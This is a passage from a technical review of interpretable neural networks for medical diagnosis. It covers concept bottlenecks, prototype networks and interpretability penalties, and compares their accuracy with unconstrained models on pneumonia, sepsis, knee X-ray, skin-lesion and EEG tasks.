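This design prevents BagNet from using the arrangement of distant parts of an image. Brendel and Bethge point out that it would treat five unconnected wheels as stronger evidence for a bicycle than an ordinary photograph of a bicycle. Radiologists judge whether a heart is enlarged partly by comparing its width with that of the chest, and a 33-pixel patch is too small to show both. On everyday photographs, the network with 33-pixel patches still had the correct label among its top five 87.6% of the time.

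The heat map shows exactly where the evidence comes from, but not how the deep network turns each patch into evidence. Looking at the highest-scoring patches helps. For the tench, a large fish, many of them showed fingers, because anglers hold up their catch for the camera. By checking patches this way, a doctor could discover that a network recognises a disease by a hospital's label on the scan.

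### Findings first, then the diagnosis

A concept bottleneck splits a network into two parts. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) write the network as f(g(x)), where g predicts named findings from the input x and f predicts the diagnosis from those findings alone. For knee X-rays, they used ten findings, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, to predict the severity of arthritis. The X-ray can affect the predicted severity only through the ten outputs of g.

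The bottleneck does not restrict how f combines the findings. If g detected fever from a temperature trace and cough from a sound recording, f could compute 0.1 + 0.6 · F · C exactly.

Koh and colleagues compare three ways to train the two parts. Here c stands for the true findings, y for the true diagnosis, and L_C and L_Y for the errors in predicting them.

- Independent training fits f to the true findings by minimising Σ L_Y(f(c), y). It fits g separately by minimising Σ L_C(g(x), c).
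- Sequential training fits g in the same way, then fits f to the findings that g predicts by minimising Σ L_Y(f(g(x)), y).
- Joint training fits both parts at once by minimising Σ [L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ · Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(x), cⱼ)].

In the joint loss, λ sets the weight given to the findings. Joint training approaches sequential training as λ grows. As λ approaches zero, it produces an ordinary network whose middle layer need not correspond to the findings.

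Suppose the cough detector misses one cough in five and never raises a false alarm. Half of the patients cough, so the detector finds no cough in 60% of patients, and one in six of those patients actually has a cough. For a patient with fever and no detected cough, the average risk is 0.1 + 0.6/6 = 0.2. A sequentially trained f learns to return 0.2. An independently trained f returns 0.1, because it was trained only on true findings.

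If a doctor then listens to the patient and confirms that there is no cough, the correct risk is 0.1. The independent network already returns 0.1, but the sequential network still returns 0.2, because its f was fitted to unreliable reports of "no cough". Koh and colleagues likewise found that the training method affects a network's accuracy, both with and without corrections from a user.

The design's main attraction is that users can correct a finding and see the diagnosis change. But Koh and colleagues stress that this shows how the network responds to the correction, not how the disease would respond if the finding itself changed. Entering "no swelling" may lower the predicted severity of arthritis even if treating the swelling would do nothing for the joint.

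The explanation is exact only from the findings onwards, and it is readable only if f is simple. Koh and colleagues made f a weighted sum of 112 attributes for identifying birds, but a small three-layer neural network for knees. In both cases g remained a black box, but its findings were more accurate than those an analyst could extract from an ordinary network after training. For knees, g's typical error was about 0.53, compared with 0.68 for a linear model fitted to the ordinary network's internal values.

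An accurate "bone spur" output could still rely on something that merely accompanies bone spurs, and it may carry information about the diagnosis beyond whether bone spurs are present. To find out which part of an X-ray a finding depends on, researchers have returned to post-hoc methods. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) applied Integrated Gradients and other gradient methods to the same knee and bird data.

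Another obstacle is that someone has to choose and label the findings. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) instead extracts recurring patterns from a trained black box and has a language model name them. The paper treats each name as only a hypothesis, so the language model also labels up to about 1,000 images per concept, and a new layer learns the concept from those labels. The network then predicts the class from a sparse weighted sum of the concepts.

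### Similarity to stored examples

A prototype network explains a classification by pointing to examples from its training data. The best-known design is ProtoPNet, which Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) introduced in *This Looks Like That*. An ordinary image network first turns a photograph into a grid of 7 × 7 cells, each described by a list of numbers, z. The network also stores lists of the same length, called prototypes, ten for each class. The similarity score of a prototype p is

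s = max over cells z of log[ (‖z − p‖² + 1) / (‖z − p‖² + ε) ],

where ‖z − p‖² is the squared distance between the two lists and ε is a small positive number. The score is high if at least one cell lies close to the prototype. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow scores 3.954 for a prototype of that species' head and 1.447 for the head of a Brewer's sparrow. These scores correspond to squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.31. A weighted sum of all the scores then gives each class its total.

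The training loss is

classification error + λ₁ · Clst + λ₂ · Sep.

Clst is the average squared distance between an image's closest cell and the closest prototype of its own class. Sep is the negative of the same average, computed with the closest prototype from any other class. Minimising the loss therefore pulls images towards prototypes of their own class and pushes them away from those of other classes.

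Each prototype is a list of numbers, which a person cannot view as an image, so training then replaces it with the nearest cell from a training image of the same class. The network can then display the matching piece of that image. Chen and colleagues proved that if the prototypes move only a little, and certain other conditions hold, this replacement can lower the correct class's score by only a limited amount.

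The weighted sum of similarity scores is exact but long. With 200 bird species there are 2,000 prototypes, so showing only the best few matches leaves out most of the calculation. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (2025) argues that such explanations need formal guarantees. The weighted sum also doesn't account for where in the image each match occurred.

The infection example shows a more basic problem. Suppose the network has one prototype, a stored patient with all three signs, and measures distance using only fever and cough. With ε = 0.0001, the similarity score s is 9.2 for a patient with both fever and cough, 0.69 for a patient with one of them and 0.41 for a patient with neither. The formula 0.055 + 0.07 · s converts these scores to risks of 0.70, 0.10 and 0.08, which are nearly correct.

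If the network measured distance by white-cell count and cough instead, every recorded patient would get the same score, and the doctor would see the same stored patient as the explanation. A prototype shows which case the network used for comparison, but not which properties it compared.

### Doubts about what prototypes show

The same ambiguity occurs in images. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) measured which visual properties produced ProtoPNet's similarity scores. For one prototype, shape mattered most overall, but some test images matched it because of their hue, texture or contrast. The picture of the prototype doesn't show which property produced a given match.

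Explanations by prototype assume that the network scores two patches as similar exactly when they look similar to a person, as Hoffmann and colleagues state in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (2021). Brendel and Bethge had already doubted this, and *This looks like what?* (2025), a review of such networks, notes that some matches do not look alike to people. It suggests changing one property, such as colour, and checking whether the prototype still matches.

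The highlighted region can also mislead. ProtoPNet makes its heat map by enlarging the 7 × 7 grid to the size of the photograph, but in a deep network a cell can depend on a much larger area than the pixels beneath it. Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, cite criticism of how ProtoPNet displays prototypes and instead use a method that traces each score back to the pixels.

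The problem is worse in vision transformers, networks in which every patch of the image exchanges information with every other. *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning* (2025) shows two bird photographs in which a transformer-based ProtoPNet responded mostly to areas outside the bird.

In *Keeping Parts Honest*, Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026) measured how much such networks depend on information from outside the explained regions. They processed each region on its own, so that the rest of the image could not affect it. On a standard set of bird photographs, the accuracy of five part- and prototype-based networks fell by 33 to 82 percentage points. Some of that drop may have occurred because the networks had never processed isolated regions, the problem that Hooker and colleagues found with deleted pixels. But retraining the last layers on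 isolated regions recovered only part of the loss.

Tomczyk and colleagues also painted over a part with the image's average colour. Existing networks still assigned the missing part 75% to 95% of its original evidence, which must have come from the rest of the image. A doctor who saw a lesion highlighted in such a network's explanation could not conclude that the lesion had led to the diagnosis.

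Their own network processes up to six parts separately and adds a term for each pair of parts, much as a term for fever and cough together would complete the infection surrogate. When a part was removed, the effect predicted by the network's explanations had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the actual effect, compared with at most 0.34 for the other networks. Each term can be traced exactly to the part or pair it comes from, but a transformer still calculates the term, so the explanation doesn't show why a part counts as evidence.

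Medical imaging papers that use prototypes rarely test whether their explanations are faithful. *Deep Prototype Learning* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 101 such papers, chosen mainly because they introduced new methods. Of these, 26 offered explanations based on parts or cases, and only four of those 26 tested faithfulness.

### Penalising networks that are hard to explain

A training penalty favours versions of the network that are easier to explain. It does not change the architecture, so the network can still compute anything it could before.

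In *Beyond Sparsity*, Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017) penalise networks that only a large decision tree can imitate. Their loss is

Σ loss(yₙ, ŷₙ) + λ · Ω(W),

where yₙ is the true outcome for case n, ŷₙ is the network's prediction and W is the list of the network's weights. To calculate Ω(W), they fit a tree to the network's yes-or-no answers, prune it and count the average number of questions it asks per case.

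For the infection model with a cut-off of 0.5, the tree checks for a fever and, if there is one, for a cough, which makes 1.5 checks on average. A network that diagnosed an infection from fever alone would need only one check. With a large enough λ, training would therefore favor that network, although it would wrongly diagnose an infection in the quarter of patients who have a fever without a cough.

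Training adjusts a network's weights by following the slope of the loss, but the size of the surrogate tree changes in jumps and has no useful slope. Wu and colleagues therefore train a second network to estimate this size, Ω, from the main network's weights, and add the estimate to the main network's loss as a penalty.

The final tree still only approximates the network. On tasks involving sepsis and HIV, the two gave the same answer for 81% to 93% of test cases, with the lowest agreement on in-hospital deaths among sepsis patients. A clinician noticed that the tree for this task predicted high mortality for some young patients without organ failure. Because the tree and the network disagreed on 19% of test cases, the network may or may not make the same odd predictions.

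Plumb, Perer and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability*, penalise networks that a linear surrogate fits badly. Their method, ExpO, minimises

(1/N) Σ [ L(f, xᵢ, yᵢ) + γ · R(f, xᵢ) ],

where L is the prediction error for case i. To calculate R, the procedure draws m points x′ around the case, fits a linear model β to the network's outputs and takes the average squared error:

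R(f, x) = (1/m) Σ (f(x′ⱼ) − β · x′ⱼ)².

In the infection example, let every neighbourhood consist of the four combinations of fever and cough, weighted equally, and let the linear model have an intercept. If L is also a squared error, the best network keeps 1/(1 + γ) of the joint effect. With γ = 1, it keeps half and returns a risk of 0.025 for neither sign, 0.175 for either sign alone and 0.625 for both. Each of these risks is off by 0.075, and the linear surrogate differs from the network by another 0.075. The penalty has moved half of the error from the explanation to the diagnosis. As γ grows, the network approaches the additive one.

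On real data, ExpO reduced the errors of LIME's surrogates by roughly a quarter or more, and by at least half for a network that predicted deaths in hospital. It also helped users in an experiment where Plumb and colleagues asked people to raise a predicted house price by changing one feature at a time, guided by LIME's explanations. The 54 people in the analysis needed an average of 8.0 steps with the ExpO network and 11.5 with an ordinary one.

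Both penalties so far reward simplicity, whatever features the network uses. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, instead penalise the use of features that an expert has marked as irrelevant:

−Σ yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σ (Aₙd · ∂/∂xₙd Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σ θᵢ².

The first term is the usual classification error over cases n and classes k, and the last keeps the network's weights θ small. In the middle term, Aₙd is 1 if the expert has marked feature d as irrelevant for case n, and 0 otherwise. For the model that recognised cancer by the patient's ID number, the hospital would mark the ID as irrelevant. The derivative measures how strongly the network's output responds to a small change in feature d.

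Ross and colleagues tested the penalty on handwritten digits with a grey square in one corner. The square's shade revealed the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network classified only 55% of the test images correctly, compared with 96% for digits without squares. Penalising the network for using the squares fixed this. In another test, two rules both gave the right answer, and the network always learned the same one. When the pixels behind that rule were marked, so that using them was penalised, the network learned the other rule. As few as 50 marked images, 0.2% of the data, were enough if every training batch included some.

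The penalty discourages the use of a feature but does not rule it out, because it measures slopes only at the training cases. Suppose the records give the white-cell count W only as 0 or 1, and a network responds to it through the curve 3W² − 2W³. The curve is flat at both values, so the penalty is zero. But the curve rises from 0 to 1 between them, so the network could still depend entirely on the count.

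The penalty also does not teach a model the right reason for a prediction. Ross and colleagues cite a model that treated asthma as a sign of lower risk in pneumonia patients, because hospitals had given those with asthma better care. Marking asthma as irrelevant would discourage the model from using it to lower its risk estimate, but would not teach the model that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous.

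## Accuracy in diagnosis from patient records

In the infection example, an additive network gave the patient with fever and cough a risk of 0.55 instead of 0.7 because its design rules out joint effects. Researchers have tested whether such constraints also reduce accuracy on real records by comparing constrained and unconstrained models on laboratory values, hourly measurements and clinical notes. Most of these comparisons use AUC, which measures how often a model ranks a patient with the disease or outcome above one without it.

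This kind of damage doesn't always lower AUC. For the infection patients, the true formula and the additive network both have an AUC of 0.80. Each ranks the patients with both fever and cough highest, and the order of the other three groups doesn't matter because their true risk is the same. But the additive network's risks are all off by 0.15, and none is above 0.6, so a doctor who used that threshold to decide whom to treat would treat nobody.

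### Pneumonia and the asthma pattern

In the mid-1990s, researchers trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks did best, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, but the researchers chose logistic regression for use with patients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues explain why in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015).

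A program that learned human-readable rules had found the asthma pattern that Ross and colleagues mention. Patients with asthma died less often because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, so a model that used the pattern to decide whom to admit might have sent them home. The researchers knew several ways to correct a neural network for asthma, but they rejected the networks because they could not tell which other such patterns the networks had learned.

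Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the pneumonia datasets with an additive model that also included terms for ten pairs of features. They built the curves from boosted trees, not neural networks. They trained the model on 9,847 patients and tested it on 4,352. They also trained a model on 195,901 patients to predict who would return to hospital within 30 days, and tested it on 100,823. Both models predict an outcome rather than a diagnosis.

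| Model | AUC, death from pneumonia | AUC, readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| One curve per feature | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Curves and pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

Caruana and colleagues give no margins of error. If the pneumonia test patients died at the dataset's overall rate, there were about 470 deaths, which implies a standard error of roughly 0.01 for each AUC. Testing the models on the same patients makes the difference between their AUCs more precise, but the additive model's lead of 0.008 over boosted trees could still be due to chance.

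The table doesn't include a neural network, but according to the text, the old networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on this dataset. That would put them at about 0.86, level with the additive model. A conference abstract on the same work, AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, also describes the additive model as equal to the best of those networks.

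The additive model learned the asthma pattern too, but this time the researchers could see it in a graph and remove or redraw the curve. They found similar patterns for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which researchers on the original project had not noticed. The readmission model is harder to inspect because it has more than 4,000 terms. For a single patient, the researchers sort the terms by how much each adds to the risk and read the first few.

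Correcting the asthma curve would probably lower the AUC slightly. The asthma patients in the test records had also received intensive care, so a model that predicts a low risk for them ranks them correctly. The hospital needs to know how those patients would fare without that care, which the test records cannot show.

### Additive networks in intensive care

Agarwal and colleagues tested additive neural networks on a similar task, predicting deaths in intensive care from 17 features. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over five test groups.

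| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.768 ± 0.008 |
| Logistic regression | 0.791 ± 0.007 |
| Additive network | 0.830 ± 0.008 |
| Unrestricted network | 0.832 ± 0.009 |
| Additive boosted trees | 0.835 ± 0.007 |
| Unrestricted boosted trees | 0.844 ± 0.006 |

(The text describes these scores as areas under the precision-recall curve, a stricter measure for rare outcomes. They look like ordinary AUCs, though. On credit-card data in which only 0.17% of transactions were fraudulent, logistic regression scored 0.975, which would be extraordinary on the stricter measure.)

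How much accuracy the constraint appears to lose depends on which models are compared. The additive network scores only 0.002 lower than the unrestricted network, well within the variation between test groups. Additive boosted trees score 0.009 lower than unrestricted ones. A hospital that wanted the most accurate model would compare the additive network with the unrestricted trees, a gap of 0.014. This means the additive network would put about 14 more pairs of patients in every thousand in the wrong order than the trees would.

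The units that let the network learn sudden jumps made almost no difference to accuracy. The AUC was about 0.829 with or without them. They did change the graphs, so two additive networks can be equally accurate and still show a doctor different relationships between bilirubin and risk.

The graphs again showed oddities in the data. Risk dropped suddenly at 332 on a measure of how well the lungs take up oxygen. Most patients had never had this measurement, and someone had filled in the average, 332, for them. Another graph showed a lower risk for patients with AIDS. Doctors thought this was probably correct, although it resembles the asthma pattern, because AIDS is more treatable than many other conditions that put people in intensive care.

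### Sepsis and HIV as the penalty grows

A designer can strengthen a training penalty gradually, unlike an additive structure. Wu and colleagues penalise networks that only a large decision tree can imitate, and they report the accuracy at each strength of the penalty λ. They used hourly records of 11,786 intensive-care patients with sepsis to predict five outcomes, including death and the need for mechanical ventilation. They also used records of 53,236 HIV patients, taken every four to six months, to predict outcomes such as death and a dangerously low count of CD4 immune cells.

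All networks in the table have 100 units. The second column gives the average number of questions the imitating tree uses for each sepsis outcome, and the other columns give AUCs.

| Penalty λ | Questions per sepsis outcome | Ventilation (sepsis) | Low CD4 count (HIV) | Death (HIV) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.8 | 0.878 | 0.698 | 0.822 |
| 70 | 12.2 | 0.881 | 0.741 | 0.821 |
| 300 | 10.8 | 0.868 | 0.726 | 0.818 |
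| 2,000 | 9.6 | 0.834 | 0.634 | 0.817 |
| 5,000 | 5.2 | 0.675 | 0.614 | 0.758 |
| 8,000 | 2.7 | 0.503 | 0.500 | 0.741 |

A moderate penalty did not reduce accuracy and sometimes improved it, probably because the unpenalised network was too large for the data. An unpenalised network with 30 units scored 0.893 for ventilation, higher than any penalised network in the table. At the strongest penalty, predictions of ventilation and low CD4 counts were no better than guessing, although predictions of death from HIV lost much less accuracy.

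The sepsis trees that a clinician found readable came from λ = 2,000, where the AUC for ventilation had already fallen by 0.045. An ordinary decision tree trained directly on the records did better on that outcome (0.851), though it was much longer. A network with only five units and no penalty reached 0.880, beat the penalised network on all five sepsis outcomes, and needed a slightly shorter tree, with 9.1 questions per outcome. A smaller network would therefore have been a better way than this penalty to get a short tree for sepsis, but not for HIV, where the five-unit network reached only 0.681 for death.

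Wu and colleagues compare the penalty mainly with two standard penalties that keep a network's weights small. At equally short tree lengths, networks trained with it had AUCs 0.05 to 0.1 higher on the sepsis task. They give no margins of error, and the size of the sepsis test group is unclear. They put it at 294 patients, but the training, validation and test groups then add up to only 9,133. A test group of 2,947 would bring the sum to the reported total of 11,786.

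Their most favourable results come from a hybrid, where a penalised network corrects the predictions of a simpler model that assigns each hour to one of a fixed number of states. For ventilation, the hybrid kept an AUC of 0.88 with a tree of only 28 questions for all five outcomes together. But the tree describes only the network's part of the prediction, so a doctor would also have to follow the simpler model.

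The hybrid's HIV results are less trustworthy. Its AUC for low CD4 counts appears to rise from 0.792 with no penalty to 0.879 with a very small penalty. But at five penalty strengths, the reported AUCs match those for ventilation in sepsis patients to four decimal places, almost certainly because of a copying error.

A longer version of the work, *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization* (2019), acknowledges a "tough trade-off" between a tree that people can follow and one that is faithful to the network. It also argues that the tree and the network should not agree perfectly, because the network should do better on difficult cases. To address the trade-off, it proposes a separate tree for each group of patients that doctors already treat as distinct, such as surgical and cardiac intensive care patients.

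ExpO, which penalizes networks that a linear surrogate fits badly, has one medical result, reported in the workshop paper *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability (HILL 2019 Version)* (2019), for networks that predicted deaths in hospital. An ordinary network was right for 83.0 ± 0.3% of patients, and one trained with ExpO for 83.4 ± 0.4%. A variant of the penalty that alters one feature at a time reduced accuracy to 82.0 ± 0.3%. Plumb and colleagues conclude that ExpO slightly improves accuracy across their datasets. On the hospital data, ExpO's gain is no larger than the margin of error, but the variant's loss exceeds it.

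### Prototypes made of laboratory ranges

Karolczak and Stefanowski (2026) extend prototype networks from images to tables in *An interpretable prototype parts-based neural network for medical tabular data*. Their model, MEDIC, sorts each measurement into one of three ranges and compares the patient with stored combinations of these ranges. One combination is a bilirubin level between 0.79 and 3.43, no enlarged liver, and no spider-shaped blood vessels on the skin.

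MEDIC was tested on three small datasets. Two were used to diagnose chronic kidney disease (158 patients) and diabetes (768 patients). The third was used to predict outcomes for 312 patients with cirrhosis, a scarring of the liver. The score is the geometric mean of sensitivity (the share of ill patients the model detects) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears).

| Model | Kidney disease | Diabetes | Cirrhosis outcome |
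|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.989 | 0.733 | 0.656 |
| Random forest | 1.000 | 0.743 | 0.674 |
| Boosted trees | 0.989 | 0.745 | 0.684 |
| Ordinary network | 1.000 | 0.738 | 0.677 |
| MEDIC | 1.000 | 0.737 | 0.689 |

These results show only that MEDIC is not much worse than the other models. Three models diagnosed kidney disease perfectly, so that task cannot separate them. For diabetes, MEDIC beat only the single decision tree, but all five scores lie within 0.013 of one another, which is less than the standard error of each score (about 0.017, with 268 diabetic patients). Karolczak and Stefanowski report no margins of error. They also appear to have chosen each model's settings using the same cross-validation that produced its score, which would make all the scores somewhat too high.

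Another problem with the cirrhosis result is that the models may have used information no doctor would have when making the prediction. One input is the number of days since the patient registered, and in a survival study that period normally ends with the patient's death or the end of follow-up.

It is also unclear how much explanation MEDIC provides in return. In the published example, it predicts death for a patient with an enlarged liver. The second most similar prototype, with a similarity of 0.846, requires a normal-sized liver, no spider-shaped vessels, very high cholesterol and high copper. The patient meets only one of these conditions, the absence of the vessels. MEDIC measures similarity between the network's internal codes for the combinations, so a high score does not mean the readable conditions match.

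### Diagnosis codes from clinical notes

Notes are harder to constrain than tables because they don't contain a fixed list of measurements. In *SHIFAMIND*, Sved and Lu (2026) built a network that reads hospital discharge summaries and assigns up to 50 common diagnosis codes. They used 113,918 admissions, 17,088 of them for testing. A doctor has already made the diagnoses and usually written them in the summary, so this task is neither diagnosis nor outcome prediction in the usual sense.

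Their main score is macro-F1, which balances missed codes against wrongly assigned ones and gives rare and common codes equal weight. They compared ShifaMind with five ordinary coding networks, of which LAAT was the strongest, and with a strict concept bottleneck that derives the codes only from 160 predicted findings.

| Model | Macro-F1 | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|
| LAAT | 0.711 | 0.947 |
| ShifaMind | 0.712 | 0.942 |
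| Strict concept bottleneck | 0.164 | 0.699 |

The difference in macro-F1 between ShifaMind and LAAT is 0.001, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.001 to 0.003. LAAT's lead in AUC is small but statistically significant. The tie in macro-F1 depends on the cut-off, which Sved and Lu fixed at 0.5 for every model. At that cut-off, ShifaMind finds more of the correct codes and LAAT assigns fewer wrong ones. Sved and Lu trained each network only once, so the interval does not include variation between training runs.

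ShifaMind matches LAAT's accuracy partly because the findings only loosely constrain how it assigns codes. It shows the doctor a score for each finding, but a separate part of the network calculates these scores, and they are not used to assign the codes. The network instead assigns codes from a list of 768 numbers, which it forms by searching the note once for each finding and averaging the results. The search labelled "fever" may also respond to other things, and Sved and Lu acknowledge that they have not validated whether the searches detect the named findings.

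Masking the words for a diagnosis's five most closely related findings lowered its predicted probability by 0.134 on average, compared with 0.020 for the other diagnoses in the same note. This shows that the predictions depend on those words, but a network with no concepts might respond in the same way.

The strict bottleneck's score of 0.164 suggests that its training went wrong, in addition to any loss from the constraint. Its 160 findings include diabetes, gout and chronic obstructive lung disease, which are also among the 50 diagnoses, so a bottleneck that recognised its findings well should have got at least those diagnoses right. The score is therefore not a fair measure of how much accuracy a true bottleneck loses either.

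### The differences in score

The table compares each constrained model with the best unconstrained model discussed above. For the tree penalty, that is the unpenalised 30-unit network. The differences come from the unrounded scores, and a minus sign means the constrained model did worse.

| Constrained model | Task | Kind of task | Measure | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curves and pairs | Death from pneumonia | Outcome | AUC | +0.008 |
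| Curves and pairs | Readmission | Outcome | AUC | 0.000 |
| Additive network | Death in intensive care | Outcome | AUC | −0.014 |
| Tree penalty, λ = 70 | Ventilation in sepsis | Outcome | AUC | −0.011 |
| Tree penalty, λ = 2,000 | Ventilation in sepsis | Outcome | AUC | −0.059 |
| ExpO | Death in hospital | Outcome | Accuracy | +0.004 |
| MEDIC | Kidney disease | Diagnosis | Geometric mean | 0.000 |
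| MEDIC | Diabetes | Diagnosis | Geometric mean | −0.009 |
| MEDIC | Cirrhosis | Outcome | Geometric mean | +0.005 |
| ShifaMind | Diagnosis codes | Coding | Macro-F1 | +0.001 |
| Strict bottleneck | Diagnosis codes | Coding | Macro-F1 | −0.547 |

The difference is smaller than 0.015 in either direction in nine of the eleven rows, so a constrained model can usually rank or classify patients from their records about as well as an unconstrained one. The evidence is much stronger for predicting outcomes than for diagnosis. Only two rows concern diagnosis, covering 926 patients in total, and one of those tasks was so easy that an ordinary network also got every patient right.

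The small differences also come from tests run by researchers who helped invent the models. The strict bottleneck is the only constrained model in the table that other researchers used as a baseline, and it did by far the worst.

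## Accuracy in diagnosis from medical images and signals

An additive network can show a doctor one curve for each named measurement in a patient record. An X-ray has millions of pixels, and a single pixel means nothing to a radiologist, so designers of image networks build explanations from larger units, such as named findings, stored examples or small patches of the image. Some of these networks are as accurate as unconstrained ones. The clearest losses of accuracy occur on mammograms and images of skin lesions.

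### Findings in knees and skin

In an early medical test, concept bottleneck networks were no less accurate than an ordinary network. In 2020 Koh and colleagues used about 36,000 knee X-rays that radiologists had graded for arthritis on a four-step scale. The ordinary network had a typical error of 0.441 grades. The bottleneck networks, which predicted ten findings before the grade, had an error of 0.418 with sequential or joint training and 0.435 with independent training. The bottlenecks did worse on photographs of birds, misidentifying 20% to 24% of them, compared with 17.5% for the ordinary network.

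Koh and colleagues also simulated a radiologist correcting the network's findings by replacing them with the recorded ones. Two corrections per X-ray reduced the error from just over 0.4 to about 0.3. The simulation leaves out the wrong corrections that a real radiologist would sometimes enter.

Knee X-rays from the same source, the Osteoarthritis Initiative, were still difficult to classify six years later. *Uncertainty-Aware Information Pursuit for Interpretable and Reliable Medical Image Analysis* (Nahiduzzaman, Korevaar and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that checks findings one at a time. It picks each finding based on the answers so far and how uncertain the other answers are, and stops once its confidence in the diagnosis is high and steady. After about seven findings, it correctly classified 60.2% of the knees and 89.6% of the breast ultrasound images.

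The stopping rule had a surprisingly large effect on accuracy. Without it, the network checked about ten findings per knee but was only 53.6% accurate. On photographs of skin lesions, the rule raised accuracy from 81.3% to 90.4% while reducing the number of findings checked from about 26 to 24. The last few answers apparently lowered accuracy, which is plausible because the training encourages the network to leave doubtful findings until the end.

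The AUC for detecting the findings was only 0.71 on the skin photographs, compared with 0.96 on ultrasound, yet the diagnoses were about equally accurate. Either a few reliable findings are enough for a diagnosis, or the predicted findings carry information that their names don't describe.

De Santis and colleagues measure the accuracy lost to a bottleneck more cleanly, because their bottleneck and black box share the same image network. They trained that network on about 10,000 photographs of skin lesions to distinguish seven diagnoses, then built a bottleneck of 73 findings on top of it. They tested both on about 1,500 other photographs.

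De Santis and colleagues also varied how many findings contribute to a decision. A finding's contribution is its score multiplied by its weight for the diagnosis. They counted how many of the largest contributions are needed to reach 95% of the total, ignoring plus and minus signs. For contributions of 6, 3, 0.6 and 0.4, the count is three, because the first two make up 90% of the total and the first three make up 96%. The table gives the accuracy when this count averages five, and the mean accuracy over six settings from 5 to 30.

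| Source of the findings | Accuracy, 5 findings | Mean accuracy, 5 to 30 findings |
|---|---|---|
| None (black box) | 79.4% | 79.4% |
| Patterns extracted from the black box | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Language model's suggestions, labelled by an object detector | 64.6% | 72.6% |
| Language model's suggestions, matched to the network's internal values | 61.4% | 67.6% |
| General visual concepts from another network | 43.9% | 56.1% |

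With five findings, the best bottleneck scored 6.6 points below the black box, or about 100 more wrong diagnoses among the 1,500 photographs. The average loss over the six settings was 3.9 points. Because some diagnoses are much rarer than others, the researchers also averaged accuracy over the seven diagnoses. On that measure, the black box scored 75.4% and the bottleneck with five findings scored 70.1%.

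All four bottlenecks become more accurate when more findings contribute, but the explanation gets longer and the findings can carry more information unrelated to their names.

The findings are not very reliable. GPT-4.1, a language model, labelled them for both training and testing. Even when tested against those labels, the network had an average AUC of 0.81 across the findings, and 0.67 for the worst tenth. But a doctor can see where a diagnosis went wrong. In one case, the network wrongly reported "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests" and diagnosed basal cell carcinoma, a type of skin cancer. When the researchers set that finding to zero, the diagnosis became correct.

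Making the step from findings to diagnosis simpler can cost a little more. Zhang, Barry and Brandao (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability*, gave each of five skin diagnoses a checklist stating which of seven findings should be present. The network chooses the diagnosis whose checklist is closest to the findings it detected. It was right for 64.8% of the photographs, compared with 66.3% for a weighted sum of the same findings. (Nahiduzzaman and colleagues' 90.4% comes from the same collection of photographs, but they used 38 findings, so the figures are not comparable.)

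Zhang and colleagues also let the network return several diagnoses when its prediction was uncertain, aiming to include the right one 95% of the time. The checklist version included it 94.4% of the time, but returned an average of 3.4 of the five possible diagnoses, so a doctor would learn little from the list. The weighted sum returned 2.2 diagnoses on average and included the right one 87.3% of the time.

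### Stored examples: breast masses and brain recordings

Prototype networks were new to medical imaging when *IAIA-BL* (Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues, 2021) adapted ProtoPNet to masses on mammograms (breast X-rays), using 1,136 images from 484 patients. The network compares the edge of a mass with stored examples of clearly defined, indistinct and spiky edges, then calculates the probability of cancer from the scores for the three types of edge.

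In the study, the explainable network classified the edges no less accurately than a black box trained on the same data. But edge classification is only a finding, and the result doesn't show whether the network recognises cancer equally well, which is what matters when deciding on a biopsy.

The researchers first tried an unmodified ProtoPNet. It reached high accuracy on the validation images, but the highlighted regions revealed that it was relying on parts of the image with no medical relevance. A radiologist then marked the relevant areas on 30 images, and the researchers penalised prototypes that responded to anything else. Both the accuracy and the explanations improved. Constraining the explanation seems to have helped the network here, probably because 484 patients are too few for it to learn by itself what to ignore.

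Prototypes have since become much more common in medical imaging. Le and colleagues counted 42 studies from 2023 and 129 from 2025, although many of these use prototypes for purposes other than explanation, such as learning from a few labelled images.

Barnett, Guo and colleagues (2024) applied the same idea to signals in *Improving Clinician Performance in Classifying EEG Patterns on the Ictal–Interictal Injury Continuum Using Interpretable Machine Learning*. They trained a prototype network on about 50,000 short recordings of the brain's electrical activity (electroencephalograms, or EEGs) from 2,711 intensive-care patients. The network learned to recognise seizures, four patterns that resemble seizures, and an "other" category. Its AUC was 0.87 for seizures and ranged from 0.80 to 0.96 across the six categories, significantly better than a corresponding black box.

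Eight medical professionals also classified 100 recordings with and without the network's assistance. Their average accuracy was 47% without it and 71% with it. The gain is large, but the sample is small. The improvement may also have come more from the network's predictions than from its explanations, so a black box that only named the pattern might have helped them as much.

### Patch evidence in diabetic eye disease

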